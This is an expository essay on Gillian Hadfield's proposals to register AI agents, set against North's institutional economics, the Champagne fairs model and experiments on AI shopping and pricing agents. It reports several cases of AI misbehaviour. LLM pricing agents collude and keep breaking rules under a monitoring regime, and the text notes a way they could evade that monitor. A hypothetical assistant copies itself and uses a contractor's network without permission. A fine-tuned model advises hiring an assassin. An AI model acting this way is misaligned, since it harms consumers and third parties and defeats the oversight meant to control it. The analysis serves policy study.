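# Economies of AI agents and Gillian Hadfield's proposals for their legal infrastructure

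## North's theory of institutions and Hadfield's idea of legal infrastructure

In an economy of AI agents, AI systems buy, sell, hire and sign contracts for people and companies, with little supervision. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, argues that such an economy will need things the law now provides only for humans and their organisations, chiefly an official identity and a party that can be sued. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which she wrote with the MIT economist Andrew Koh, sets out the economic case. Much of their reasoning parallels institutional economics, the study of how rules and their enforcement make trade possible, and especially the work of the economic historian Douglass North.

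Hadfield's recurring example is a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023. An AI system is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes what passing the test would involve. The system might commission a market survey, look up the product regulations, which it might or might not comply with, sign supply contracts, and rent warehouse space on terms that settle who bears the risk of loss. It would set prices and fill orders, and it might hire people for particular tasks.

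If the goods arrive faulty, or a rival complains that they infringe a patent, several legal questions arise: who is the party to the supply contract, who is legally responsible for any infringement or for the treatment of the people hired, and who may sue if the supplier lied.

Hadfield defines an AI agent as an AI system that takes a fairly general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with tools that affect the world, such as email or a contract. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here whoever put up the $100,000. A counterparty is anyone who transacts with the agent, such as the supplier, the warehouse or the shopper. An unpaid supplier may have no way of finding out who the principal is, so Hadfield calls it glib to say that the principal is simply responsible for everything.

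### Trade among strangers

North's *Institutions* (1991) defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social dealings. These include formal constraints, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. His *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992) includes how people enforce both kinds in the definition. It also distinguishes institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations such as firms and political parties, which are the players.

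Institutions matter to an economy because they set its transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, measuring what is exchanged, and making and enforcing an agreement. Measurement accounts for more of these costs than it might seem. North's example is a shopper who pays $3 for twenty oranges but wants juice, flavour and vitamin C, none of which is on the price tag. In the 1991 essay he cited an estimate that the visible part of transaction costs, which passes through markets, grew from 25 percent of American gross national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970.

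North used game theory to explain when people keep bargains. People who care only about wealth will usually cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's past behavior, and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain under the opposite conditions. Trade within a village meets the conditions for cooperation, so it needs little formal law. Overseas trade does not, and for a long time merchants sent a relative along with the cargo. As trade outgrew families, merchant guilds wrote codes of conduct and threatened to shun members who broke them. Notaries, consuls and merchant courts followed.

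North's *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) argues that such voluntary arrangements reach a limit when strangers exchange complicated things over long periods, because the gains from cheating grow and purely voluntary enforcement costs too much. A state that can coerce enforces contracts more cheaply because it spreads the cost over everybody's contracts. North worried that such a state could also use its power to rob the people who make the contracts, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build one that would act as an impartial third party.

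North also did not expect good institutions to appear just because traders would benefit from them. He wrote in 1991 that in the bazaars of North Africa and the Middle East, people haggle constantly, weights and measures are only partly standardized, and traders make money by knowing more than the other side. Voluntary organizations that would supply reliable information do not form there, because there are no effective courts to make them worthwhile.

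Suleyman's agent is at the difficult end of North's scale in every respect, because the supplier may never deal with it again, knows nothing about its past, and faces many similar agents.

### The judge at the Champagne fairs

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled how strangers might trade honestly when no state can enforce their promises. The Champagne fairs, a centre of European commerce in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, inspired the model. Merchants there often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, so a dishonest merchant could deliver poor goods and never come back.

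Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. If both traders are honest, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns α, which is more than 1, and the honest trader loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. In a single trade, each trader therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

If everybody knew everybody's history, no judge would be necessary, because the next merchant to meet a cheat could punish him on behalf of the last one. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this works even if no pair ever meets twice, so long as traders value future business enough. Take the information away, and in their model everyone cheats at every opportunity. The judge's job is to put back just enough information. Each round goes as follows:

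1. Before trading, each merchant can pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or otherwise. If either failed to ask, or the record shows an unpaid judgment, neither deals honestly, which amounts to a refusal to trade.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated can complain, at a cost C, but only if he paid for the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge, who in the basic model always finds the truth, awards damages J to an honest victim.
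5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him. Paying costs him f(J), which may exceed what the victim receives, since moving wealth over long distances can waste some of it.
6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any refusal, and later partners who ask will learn of it.

Checking a stranger's record benefits the whole community, so each merchant would rather leave it to others. The third step gives him a selfish reason to check, because he can complain only if he has made the enquiry.

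Honest trade under these rules is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by departing from it, if and only if

(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C).

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a merchant values the next trade relative to the present one. The left-hand side is the value of all his future honest trade after fees. If damages cost more than that, a cheat will abandon the market instead of paying. The right-hand condition is that damages cost the cheat at least what he gained by cheating and are large enough to make the victim's complaint worthwhile.

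Milgrom and colleagues give a harsh numerical example. Cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the enquiry fee takes a third of an honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and only half of what a cheat pays reaches the victim. If an honest profit is 1, the cheat gains an extra 6, and he must pay 6 to cover the victim's costs of 3. With δ at 0.9, his future trade after fees is worth two-thirds of 9, which is also 6, so he is just willing to pay and gains nothing by cheating. Because nobody then cheats, nobody complains, and each merchant pays only the fee.

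In an extension of the model, a dishonest judge threatens to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader bribes him. Traders who expect one bribe to lead to endless further demands will refuse and stay away, so the judge loses his fee and gets no bribe. Deterring him this way takes slightly more patience than honest trade does, so with the numbers above, δ has to rise to about 0.91. The article leaves open the harder problem of a trader who does owe money and bribes the judge to hide it.

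States eventually replaced this kind of enforcement. They could seize a defaulter's goods or jail him, so merchants no longer needed to pay for information about every stranger. On this account, merchants already had some enforcement, and the state made it cheaper.

How much of this happened in Champagne is doubtful. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the fairs and found that public institutions enforced the contracts there, not private or guild-like bodies. They attribute to the 1990 article the claim that private enforcement is enough to support international trade. The article is a little more careful, since it allows that the judge might be a local official and notes that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review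 for Truth on the Market, adds that some researchers question whether the merchants' supposed common legal code existed. The mathematics still holds, but only as a demonstration of what could work. The correction does little to weaken Hadfield's proposal, since she wants governments to keep the register, but it does more to weaken the hope that private platforms could police agents by themselves.

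The model also assumes that the judge can identify each merchant and that merchants want to return. A merchant who could return next season under a new name would escape an unpaid judgment. If a principal sets up an agent for one job and then deletes it, the agent has no future business to lose (δ is zero), so a bad record would have an effect only if it followed the principal. Hadfield's proposal to register agents addresses this gap.

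### What Hadfield means by legal infrastructure

Hadfield used the term "legal infrastructure" before her work on AI. *Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy* (2012) started from her conversations with the chief lawyers of large companies, which were rich but could not buy the legal help they needed. Kent Walker of Google told her that no dispute in ten years had depended on the precise language of a non-disclosure agreement, yet the company still spent a great deal of time negotiating that language. When Google bought YouTube, it had to comply with the laws of more than 100 countries and could not find an outside adviser who had done this before.

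In that article, legal infrastructure means the legal resources that people, organisations and regulators can use to govern their relationships. It includes statutes and court decisions, but Hadfield puts more weight on contract templates, court procedures, lawyers' know-how and shared beliefs about who is likely to be liable. The blog post *Legal Infrastructure* (2017) quotes a passage from her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017) about the "long list of legal resources" that a new business needs.

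By 2026 Hadfield uses "legal infrastructure" more narrowly, to mean the rules, institutions and processes that produce and implement substantive rules, as distinct from the substantive rules themselves. The 2012 article already moved toward this meaning when it described a "deeper level" of infrastructure, the restrictions on who may produce legal rules and legal services.

In Suleyman's case, for example, a statute that makes the principal liable for every contract the agent signs is substantive law, while a public record in which the supplier can look up the principal is infrastructure. North's term "institutions" covers both. The statute doesn't help the supplier without something like the public record.

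Hadfield and North also focus on different problems. North sees enforcement as the main obstacle and concludes that complex economies need a coercive state. In 2012, Hadfield largely took courts and police for granted and argued that the problem was how law gets made. She thought too much of it came from public bodies and a closed legal profession, and that markets would often design better legal tools. Her later proposals for AI still give private regulators a large role, but governments would license them.

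### Incomplete contracts and AI rewards

Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not say what should happen in every circumstance. North observed in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* that the parties to a long contract deliberately leave some future disputes to the courts, and that they rely on reputation, convention and accepted standards of conduct to settle much of what else the contract leaves open.

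Hadfield and Koh apply the same idea to the training of AI systems, citing "Incomplete contracting and AI alignment", a 2019 paper by Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Like a principal writing a contract, a designer who trains a system with rewards cannot specify the right choice in every situation. As a result, nobody can be sure what the system is optimising, which is the alignment problem in economists' terms. Hadfield and Koh give the example of a model that researchers fine-tuned to write code with security holes. The model also began advising a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, though it had not been fine-tuned to do so.

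When people make contracts, much of what fills the gaps comes from outside the contract. A human manager told to "make $1 million" would know not to sell toys that a regulator has recalled. Hadfield and Koh describe how firms rely on informal agreements that no court would enforce. The parties keep these agreements because they value the relationship, and they settle unforeseen cases by shared norms. Hadfield and Koh ask how to build agents that are "normatively competent" in this way. They note that informal agreements among people usually rest on payments, but developers typically train agents on narrow goals such as the number of customers served, so it is unclear what such an agent would gain by keeping an agreement or lose by breaking it.

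The analogy between contracts and rewards is useful but loose. A contract binds someone who already has aims, whereas a reward helps to form the agent's aims. A judge can also read missing terms into a contract afterwards, but cannot revise a reward after the agent has acted. Courts can therefore decide who pays for what an agent did, and the prospect of paying may make developers and principals more careful, but this does not by itself give the agent the norms that its training left out.

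### How much of this comes from North

Neither *An Economy of AI Agents* nor Hadfield's 2026 article cites North, so describing her proposals as his theory applied to AI is an interpretation. Hadfield and Koh do cite some related work. They cite a 1994 article on the merchant guild by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast when discussing private institutions that supported trade before the regulatory state. Milgrom and Weingast were North's co-authors on the Champagne model. Hadfield and Koh also cite James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* on official identity, and recount how China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames in order to tax and conscript people. They cite the economist Oliver Williamson on transaction costs as a reason why firms do not grow forever. North complained in 1990 that Williamson's approach did not treat enforcement as a variable to explain, and enforcement is the part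 of North's theory that bears most directly on agents nobody can sue.

Hadfield's accounts of this history differ somewhat. In their chapter, Hadfield and Koh present merchants' organisations as private solutions to market failure that kept records of past behaviour and shut out those who cheated. In Hadfield's 2026 article, guilds hold exclusive rights from a ruler, who shares in the proceeds through taxes, and they use membership lists to control who may enter a trade. Guilds could have done both. A register of AI agents could also both exclude cheats and restrict entry, and its main function would matter a good deal to small developers.

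## The proposal to register AI agents, 2023 to early 2025

Hadfield proposed registering AI models, the trained neural networks on which products such as ChatGPT run, before she proposed registering agents. In July 2023, she published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). It pointed out that governments knew only what companies had chosen to tell them about the largest models they were building.

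They wanted each country to keep a register of models, starting at a capability level near or slightly above GPT-4's. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. Hadfield's 2026 article adds known risks and the safety tests developers have run to the list of disclosures. A developer that hid or faked information would at least lose its registration, and it would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services.

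The register would set no safety standard. Existing laws banned many of the worst uses, and nobody in government knew enough about the models to write good rules for them. Registry staff would learn what was being built, and legislators could add requirements later. The threshold was set at GPT-4 because governments could not see what was being built beyond that level. Hadfield did not claim that danger began there. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, developed the idea in detail.

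Hadfield and her co-authors also expected registration to distinguish companies by motive, because harmless ones would mostly comply and evasion would give the police a reason to look closer. This seems plausible for the few companies able to train such models, but less so for agents, which almost anyone can start.

Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers of frontier AI must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This is similar to the 2023 proposal, except that the proposal would register each model rather than its developer.

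### From models to agents

In a Fortune article, *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) extended the registration proposal to AI agents. People have to show identification to get a job, and to start a business they have to register a unique name, an address and a person who can be sued. An AI agent could open a shop without doing any of this. Its principal might volunteer a name, but a scammer would not. Even if a victim could trace the agent to a human, doing so would cost money. People enforce a rule less often when enforcement is expensive, so the rule deters less.

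The contents of a model register can be secret because they are for the government's use, but at least part of an agent register has to be public so that a supplier who hasn't been paid can find out where to send legal papers. Hadfield still wanted models registered first, because only the AI companies knew how soon capable agents would arrive.

### How registration would work

Her 2026 article gives the fullest version. Agents would need public, durable and traceable identification, modelled on company registration. A company's filing lists an address and someone authorised to receive legal documents, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. If Suleyman's agent failed to pay for its stock, the supplier would look up the agent's entry and serve papers on whoever was named there. Registration doesn't settle whether that should be the user, the developer or the agent itself,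 which is a question of liability law.

The supplier would have had to check the entry before any of this. Employers must verify that a new hire may work, banks must verify that a business exists, and both face penalties if they don't. Hadfield would put the same duty on anyone who deals with an agent. Merchants in the Champagne model checked so that they could complain later, whereas Hadfield relies on penalties to make people check. In her view, placing the duty on buyers spreads enforcement across the market and leaves the state with less policing to do. She also thinks it reaches foreign developers, who cannot sell to law-abiding customers without registering.

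It is less clear who would face penalties. The 2023 model proposal covered individual buyers as well as companies and governments, while the 2026 version mentions commercial purchasers. For agents, the Fortune article uses the word "anyone", which would include ordinary shoppers.

The duty to check also gives the state what Hadfield calls an off-switch. If an agent breaks the law, or its training does not meet later standards, the authority revokes its registration. Law-abiding counterparties then stop dealing with the agent, and it loses most of its economic value. This risk gives the people behind it a reason to train and run it properly. For models, Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the registration every time it sends the model a request.

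"Off-switch" is a strong term for revoking an agent's registration, because the program can go on sending emails or trading with people who never check whether it is registered. Revocation is closer to striking a company off the register. The 2026 article doesn't cover what would happen to contracts that an agent had partly performed when its registration ended, such as an order for goods that the supplier had already shipped.

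Private registers could serve some of the same purposes, and Hadfield notes that people are exploring them. But she objects that a private register binds only its members and the parties to a transaction. If an agent sells a toy that infringes a patent on a marketplace with its own register, the marketplace can refund the buyer and expel the agent because both accepted its terms. The patent holder never accepted those terms and may have no right to see the register. Competing private registers would also split the market into separate systems. Hadfield concludes that outsiders need a public register to pursue their claims.

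### Surnames, citizens and companies

Hadfield draws much of her support from historical examples, but they do not all support the same point. China's Qin rulers imposed surnames, which shows that a state can give official identities to a whole population that had managed without them. But the surnames served the state, as the model register would, so they are a weaker precedent for a register that helps traders. A surname also belonged to a person, who, unlike an AI agent, could be in only one place at a time.

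Hadfield and Koh also cite ancient Athens, where a man became a citizen only by registering in his father's village unit, and needed citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court. This example is closer to their point because legal identity and access to the market went together. But the Athenians were recording an existing fact, who a man's parents were, and no such fact settles where one software agent ends and the next begins. Athens also shows that registers exclude people, since only the legitimate sons of two Athenian parents qualified.

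The best parallel is a company, which also has no body and must register before it can sue or be sued. In practice, though, setting up a company takes paperwork and fees, while copying an agent costs almost nothing. A company register may also reveal less than a claimant needs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that many American states let limited liability companies keep their owners' names private. If such a company had no assets and could register as the party responsible for an agent, the supplier would know whom to sue but might still collect nothing.

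### What "Infrastructure for AI Agents" adds

An entry in a register doesn't help a supplier who cannot tell whether the agent it is dealing with is the one in the entry. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, work on this problem, with Hadfield as one of three senior authors. By agent infrastructure they mean technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape what agents do to the world and to each other. They compare it to road safety, where driving lessons change the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras work on whoever happens to be driving. The infrastructure has three functions:

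- Attribution connects actions and other information to particular agents or people. One method is identity binding, which first verifies who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent. A phone system could, for example, attach the controller's identity to an agent's internet calls, which would make scams easier to punish.
- Interaction covers how agents deal with others. A website might give agents a separate channel. If a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that channel and go on serving humans.
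- Response covers detecting harm and putting it right. Two users might let their agents make a payment on condition that a neutral monitor can reverse it if one agent turns out to have hijacked the other.

The second and third functions do much more than a legal register, which mostly helps after a loss and through a court. A channel can limit damage while it is happening, and a reversal can undo it without a lawsuit. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals could make users careless about supervising their agents. The third function is also the least developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as "less mature".

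Two of their cautions also apply to Hadfield's register, and one concerns certificates. TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checking, and a 2009 study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. Registration alone doesn't guarantee an agent's quality, but customers may assume it does.

A bad system can also be very hard to replace once everyone uses it. The protocol that routes internet traffic does not verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a safer version of the protocol. An insecure ID scheme for agents could last just as long.

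### Copies and short-lived agents

Hadfield herself raised the most obvious difficulty in the Fortune article. It is hard to say what counts as one agent when software can run in many places at once and an agent might disappear and later reconstitute itself. She replied that law routinely creates "artificial boundaries around things so we can deal with them". It gives each business a unique name, protects trademarks that anyone could copy, and requires a partnership to dissolve formally before it can disappear. She called the task "eminently doable".

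Arbel and colleagues test this with a story set in 2030. A user asks an AI assistant to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, when the small agents no longer exist, the FBI arrives because something in the swarm had used a defence contractor's network without permission.

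They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on a unit that will change its behaviour in response.

Hadfield's reply works well for thin identity. A statute can treat the whole swarm as acting under one registration, much as a company answers for staff who come and go. Chan and colleagues also describe IDs that would link sub-agents to the agent that created them. The reply works much less well for thick identity, because wherever a legislature draws the boundary of an agent, it cannot make the goals inside that boundary consistent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain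 Betty.

How much this matters depends on whom the law is meant to deter. Thin identity may be enough if the aim is to deter principals. Arbel and colleagues think it won't be, because principals cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do, and they propose AI-run companies as a remedy.

Even if the law aims only at principals, revoking an agent's registration may achieve little, because the principal could register a copy the same afternoon. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, describes stable registration as only half the task. The harder half is preventing one operator from passing off many agents as independent, and the paper finds no current standard that guarantees such prevention.

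Estonia's government has drafted a plan under which individuals could register an "agent code" linked to them in a shared register, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). At first each person could register only one agent, and companies could register none. This is the sort of artificial boundary Hadfield has in mind. It would make the copying trick harder, provided the state did not issue a new code after revoking the old one, but it would not suit a business that runs thousands of agents.

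### Agents that hide and open-weight models

Checks at boundaries help with agents that disclose they are agents. An agent that poses as a human doesn't trigger the duty to check, because its counterparty doesn't know it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues report that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, tend to be unreliable, and that services that also deal with ordinary software would struggle to require IDs only from agents.

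Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary checking would fail, and a legal duty to check addresses some better than others. It works best against wilful blindness, where a business avoids asking because it would rather not know. Against agents that present false credentials, the duty needs cryptography to expose forgeries. If both sides want secrecy, as in money laundering, neither will check, and the duty only adds another offence to charge them with if they are caught. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check, and registration can help afterwards only if the vehicle can be traced to an entry.

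Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier to hide from a registry. Hadfield left open whether a business using one internally should have to check that the model is registered. She also noted that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell outside her definition of the frontier, but newer models have made that description out of date. Suspending a model's registration would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

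Agent registration works somewhat better for open models, because it applies when an agent trades, whichever model it runs on and whether or not the developer cooperates. An agent running on somebody's own computer still needs a supplier and a bank to trade, but one that only sends spam or breaks into networks may need neither. Chan and colleagues suggest that people and other agents who encounter a locally run agent could report its behavior, since no intermediary can monitor it.

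### Privacy and the cost of checking

Registration reduces anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could discourage whistleblowers and expose users to harassment, and that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable targets. The experts in the Daily Baltic report also warned that Estonia's plan could create security risks.

Hadfield's writings differ on how visible the responsible person should be. In Fortune she wanted that person disclosed in any AI transaction, while her paper with Chan would let a trusted intermediary hold the name and release it only when needed, for instance for legal action. Arbel and colleagues also favour confidentiality and compare it to a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is. Artificial boundaries can help because the law can separate the address for legal papers from the owner's identity,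 as it already does for companies. But they don't settle who may learn the owner's identity, or on what grounds.

Each check should be cheap, since Arbel and colleagues expect it to take between 100 and 300 milliseconds, using methods like those that browsers already use to verify websites. As in the Champagne model, a low fee for checking makes honest trade easier to sustain. Sellers would still have to pay to install the system and would lose sales by turning away customers who won't identify themselves. These costs would weigh most on small sellers. The law can reduce that burden by limiting who has to check. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version that would apply only in fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, just as banks now face stricter identity rules than coffee shops. Under that version, the supplier in Suleyman's test would probably have no duty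 to check.

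## The economic argument of "An Economy of AI Agents", 2025

Hadfield wants registration to make agents and the people behind them behave better. Whether it would depends partly on how agents behave in markets, which economists are only beginning to find out. Hadfield and Koh's chapter, revised in December 2025, surveys open questions for a handbook on the economics of transformative AI and contains no new model or data. It reports theorems, such as those on traders who can erase their own records, and experimental findings, such as that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. The claims that matter most for policy, that agents will need an official identity and may need licences, are Hadfield and Koh's own conjectures.

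### Why economists cannot simply relabel their models

Economists usually model a person as ranking the possible outcomes and choosing the best available option. Some experiments have found that language models choose in much the same way, and that when they don't, they can show the same biases as humans. These findings give economists some reason to apply their existing models of consumers to AI agents.

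Hadfield and Koh resist this for several reasons. Other experiments cast doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. Findings also go out of date quickly. Their September 2025 draft cited a test of strategic reasoning on which the best model of 2024 did only 33 percent better than guessing, but they had dropped it by December. Markets can also magnify small differences in behaviour, because every trader reacts to the others. For example, a slight tendency to follow a rival's price rise, which would matter little in one shop, could keep prices high across a whole market if every shop's agent had it.

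Other differences would remain no matter how good the models became. Unlike people, programs can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If each player submits a program that cooperates only with an identical program, neither can gain by submitting a different one.

This suggests that agents might sometimes manage without courts, but the theorem is hard to apply to Suleyman's agent and its supplier because the agents on the two sides would rarely be identical. Even two copies of one neural network can behave differently if their principals give them different instructions.

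Agents may also be able to choose what they remember, or to change their own preferences partway through a negotiation. Game theorists have no settled way to analyse a player who cannot tell which round of the game it is in.

### When shopping agents distort prices

Under the first welfare theorem, the usual benchmark for markets, competition in idealised conditions leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Agents should bring real markets closer to those conditions, since they can search and compare prices with little effort. But no one can tell an agent everything they want, and this matters more in some transactions than in others. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a companion chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, compares selling a house with buying one. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about dozens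 of things, from the commute to the neighbours.

Hadfield and Koh's September draft describes a result that the economist Annie Liang proved about this problem. In Liang's model, AI "clones" search for a match for their human among an unlimited number of other clones, but each clone represents its human slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on the clones.

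If an agent buys the wrong thing, its principal bears the loss, but if many agents make similar mistakes, prices change for everybody and stop reflecting what people want. According to Hadfield and Koh, this second problem does not arise if each buyer is too small to affect the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose 10,000 agents should each buy ten oranges, and each is equally likely to buy one too many or one too few. Total demand will typically be off by about 100 oranges in 100,000, which hardly affects the price. If the agents are all copies of one model that buys one too many, demand is off by 10,000. The copies then act like a single large buyer, so the first condition may also fail.

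Experiments suggest that agents do tend to err in the same direction. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI assistants shopped for customers and other agents responded on behalf of businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

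When the search tool gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, the assistants did worse when given longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

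Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a ten- to thirty-fold advantage. Because the models share this bias, their mistakes are not independent, as the condition requires. The bias would also reward a business for replying quickly instead of cutting its prices. These were models of 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Bansal and colleagues also suspect that their design choices contributed to the trouble with long lists.

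Agents' mistakes can help consumers. A theoretical paper by Yifan Dai and Koh shows that when agents' choices depart from what their users want, sellers may respond by charging less, and the saving can exceed the harm from the mistakes. So theory alone doesn't settle whether imperfect shopping agents leave people worse off.

### Collusion, contracts and fines

A different worry is that sellers' agents could learn to charge more than the competitive price. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that independent pricing programs could learn to do this by trial and error, without communicating. Sara Fish and colleagues reported similar behaviour by language models in 2024. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence of it in Germany's retail petrol market, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

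The findings are better established than their explanations. One possible explanation is that the programs don't explore enough. A program that undercuts its rival a few times and does badly may stop trying and never learn that undercutting would have been profitable. In one study, forcing programs to explore moved prices back toward the competitive level. If this explanation is right, some collusion is a learning error, and laws against price-fixing agreements wouldn't apply to it because there was no agreement.

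Contracts may help agents cooperate where cooperation is desirable. In 2022, Andreas Haupt and colleagues found that agents learning by trial and error cooperated more when they could write formal contracts with each other. But the simulation enforced the contracts automatically, and North thought enforcement was the hardest part to provide.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement more directly in *Institutional AI*. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two goods. Agents in such markets tend to divide the goods between them, so that each firm has one nearly to itself. The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some runs both agents used the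 same model, and in others they used different ones.

Under the first, the agents simply maximised profit. Under the second, their instructions also banned collusion. Under the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion, and offenders faced warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Each round, the agents also received a notice about their status and how to recover from a penalty.

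| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and with GPT-5 Mini the average score was higher with the ban than without it. Penalties worked much better, which fits the condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The agents still broke the rules, however. The system issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty or warning.

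The experiment's measure of success could miss some collusion. The collusion score depends on how concentrated each market is and how far each firm specialises, and the enforcement program monitors both of these too. If the two firms cut their output of both goods by the same proportion, prices would rise but neither measure would change. Some agents could therefore have switched to colluding in this way. Average total profits were about 16 percent lower than in the market without rules, which is some evidence against this, but fines may account for part of the difference.

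The firms also could not leave and return under another name. The simulation's design therefore gave the enforcer the persistent identities that Hadfield wants registration to provide.

### What records can and cannot do

If an enforcer cannot reach a cheat, deterrence depends more on the threat of losing future trade. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that self-interested people who keep changing partners can still cooperate, because cheating one partner brings punishment from others. In one of his examples, this works even though each person knows only their own experience. Someone who has been cheated starts cheating too, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the original cheat.

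That threat works in small communities. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) explains that people in large communities need some information about their partners' pasts. Kandori showed that a label on each trader, updated by a fixed rule, can be enough.

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows why identity matters to such a system. Suppose a principal's agent earns 10 in every round of honest trade. Cheating earns 30 once, and then nobody deals with the agent again. Let d be the discount factor, which is what 1 earned next round is worth now (the Champagne model calls it δ). Honest trade for ever is worth

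10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10 / (1 − d).

This is at least 30 when d is at least 2/3, so a principal who is patient enough stays honest.

Now suppose that after cheating, the principal can buy a clean identity for c in the next round and keep trading. Cheating brings in an extra 20 now and costs c one round later, which is equivalent to d × c now. Honesty therefore also requires d × c to be at least 20. If d is 0.9, c must be at least about 22.2. Permanent exclusion would have cost this principal 90 in future trade, more than enough to deter cheating. But if a new identity costs only 5, the principal does best by cheating and buying a new identity every round.

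Markets can raise c by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting such treatment from established traders. In the illustration, refusing to trade with any new identity for three rounds would cost a returning cheat 27.1, which is enough to deter cheating, but it would cost an honest newcomer the same amount. A register that ties agents to a verified person or company could make a fresh start expensive for cheats without imposing this cost on everybody, provided it didn't let the same principal register again with a clean record.

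Records must also be hard to erase. Pei considers traders who can delete the evidence of any past action, much as a restaurant might bribe a customer to remove a bad review. Partners see the remaining evidence but not how many times the trader has traded. Pei proves that if cheating is always the better choice in a single trade, traders who live long enough will almost always cheat, however patient they are.

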